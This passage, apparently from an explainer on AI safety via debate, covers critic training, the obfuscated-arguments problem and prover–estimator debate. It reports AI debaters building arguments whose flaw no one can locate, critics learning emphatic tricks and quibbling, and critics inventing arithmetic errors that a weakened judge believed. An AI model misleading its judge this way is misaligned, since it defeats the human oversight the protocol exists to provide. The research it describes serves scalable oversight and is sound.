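Training can solve the problem if the critic gets enough chances. If each visit to the question samples 16 critiques, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one contains the refutation. When exactly one does, its reward is 1 and the average is 1/16, so the update strongly reinforces it. The chance of finding the refutation over ten visits is only 15%. But if the same kind of flaw turns up in many questions, the critic has a 95% chance of finding the refutation within 3,000 critiques.

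Rollout scores should therefore become more reliable for common mistakes than for mistakes specific to one question. Meanwhile, a critic can learn tricks, such as emphatic language, that help it on every question. Arnesen and colleagues expect verdicts to become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, as long as the debaters' ability to refute keeps pace with their ability to argue. Turn scores based on rollouts depend on the same condition.

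### When nobody can locate the false step

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which they encountered in experiments where people debated physics questions.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and widely used encryption depends on that being impractical. The honest debater can therefore only reply that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater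 can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

A judge might see through this example by learning that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. In the physics debates, however, Barnes and Christiano found no feature that reliably separated such arguments from honest ones. Their recipe for building such an argument starts with a claim that supports the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. If the answer is wrong, this claim should be true about half the time. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process to support the claim. A finished argument for a wrong answer must contain a flaw, but even the debater who built it may not know where the flaw is.

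Scoring the validity of individual steps fails to separate an obfuscated argument from an honest one. Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. A perfectly calibrated scorer gives every step 0.999. It gives the same scores to an honest 1,000-step argument in which each step has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. For both arguments, the average and the minimum are 0.999 and the product is 0.37. Yet the obfuscated argument is certainly flawed, while the honest one has a 37% chance of being flawless. Checking eight random steps of the obfuscated argument would find the false step 0.8% of the time.

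The critic's turn is just as hard to score. "There is an error, but I can't find it" is a true and useful statement about the obfuscated argument. A checker that requires a specific flaw, like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, would give it no credit, but accepting general suspicion would also reward critics who attack sound arguments. One prompt that Kenton and colleagues tested was a compromise, in which a critic that couldn't find an error had to point the judge to the part of the solution most worth checking. But the critic was still rewarded for votes against the solution, and it learned to quibble just as it did with the usual prompt.

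Obfuscation may be a smaller problem in ordinary debates. Barnes and Christiano say that its benefit to a dishonest debater is less obvious in free-form debates, where ambiguity and changing the subject already work well. It also isn't a problem for arguments that are short enough to check in full, or so well supported that only many errors could overturn them. It is most serious for long arguments in which every step matters, which are also the hardest for people to check without help.

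*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has the debaters write out the reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The judge then needs human opinions on only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the reasoning is. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

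### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic an easier job. A prover breaks its claim into several subclaims. An estimator says how likely they are to be true, including how they depend on each other, but doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimate for it is too low, too high or about right. The debate continues in this way until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. In each round, the prover earns

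weight × c × (z − p),

where p is the estimator's probability for the claim under examination, and c is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, z is the person's judgement, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws truth values for the new subclaims from the estimator's own probabilities, and z is 1 if those values would make the claim true. The early rounds therefore test whether the estimator is consistent, and only the last round needs a person. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

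Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and both sides know only that exactly one is false. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9 and adds that exactly one is false, so it puts the chance that all ten are true at zero. A scorer that rated each subclaim separately and multiplied the results would get 0.35. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, its average gain before weighting, once someone checks the subclaim, is

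0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains only if it has information about the subclaims that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. So the estimator can safely answer honestly that one of the subclaims is wrong but it can't identify which one.

The estimator can't win by giving every subclaim a low probability, either. If it gives a true subclaim a probability of 0.2, a prover with a more accurate estimate can answer "too low" and gain 0.8 when a person confirms the subclaim. The weights grow from round to round, so an error exposed late outweighs anything the estimator gained earlier.

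This protection also works against some honest arguments. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend heavily on small errors. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity to errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The majority disappears only if a quarter of the supportive studies are flawed. If those flaws fall at random, the conclusion is certain to change while each supportive study has a 1/4 chance of being flawed, so ρ = 1/(1/4) = 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because an error in one randomly chosen step invalidates it.

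The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. It is therefore poorly suited to mathematical proofs, the setting for most research on step supervision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

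For stable arguments, the protocol also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per round and four rounds, a critic who attacks subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 10,000 debates. With ρ = 4, in theory, on the order of 4⁴ = 256 debates are enough to give a useful training signal.

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will find it. It constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. The bound on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to the best reply. These extra updates could also help in ordinary debates, where the value of a turn changes.

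Guan and Hou followed that advice, updating the estimator five times as often as the prover. They used models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages, and neither side learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's behaviour hardly changed. Even a 3-billion-parameter prover often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the main claim. The rewards were also noisy and only weakly related to correctness. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, so whether the protection works remains open.

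For ordinary debates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a simpler use of probabilities. Both debaters estimate how likely each step of an argument is to be true, then compare their estimates. The judge would examine the steps where they disagree widely. This wouldn't expose the problem with the 1,000-step argument, because both debaters would give every step a probability of 0.999.

### A turn is closer to a solution than to a step

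In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the proposer's first turn is a complete solution to a competition problem. A turn score gives that solution a single number, even if it has 15 steps. Researchers who study mathematical reasoning would call that a score for the whole solution, however carefully the scorer read the steps. The closest equivalent of process supervision would be to score the steps inside the turn.

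A debate has few turns, which makes it easier to assign credit between them, but each turn can mix good and bad claims. If a turn makes ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, only 60% of turns will be entirely true. A strict validity score would reject the other 40%, most of which contain just one false claim. Averaging over claims would penalize those turns less, but it would also give 0.9 to a turn with nine trivial truths and one decisive lie. The scorer therefore has to work out which claims matter to the debate, which is already much of the judge's job.

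### The critic already gives feedback on steps

Separate turn scores may be redundant if debate already provides process feedback through the critic. In their experiments, Kenton and colleagues usually prompt the critic to identify the single error that changes the outcome, which is close to what a human labeller marks in a written solution. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes its protocols as a type of process-based feedback, in which two AI systems compete to show a limited judge whether a result came from reasoning the judge would endorse. Uesato and colleagues also mention debate as a way to give people the understanding they need to supervise a process.

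The judge receives a critique that locates the mistake but turns it into a vote on the whole solution, so the proposer's training update doesn't include the location. Knowing the location is what gave step labels their advantage in the controlled experiment by Lightman and colleagues. A designer could use it by lowering the reward only from the disputed step onwards, as long as something confirms that the objection is right.

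Even a correct objection may not decide the verdict. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. In the earlier problem about face masks, a critic could rightly object to the phrase "2 days in a day", but the proposer should still win because the answer of 12 is correct. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who accepts an objection may then have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming a single flaw.

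A critic can also help train a proposer without correctly locating errors. When Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge believed them, yet the proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the usual level. Honest critiques might have helped the proposer more.
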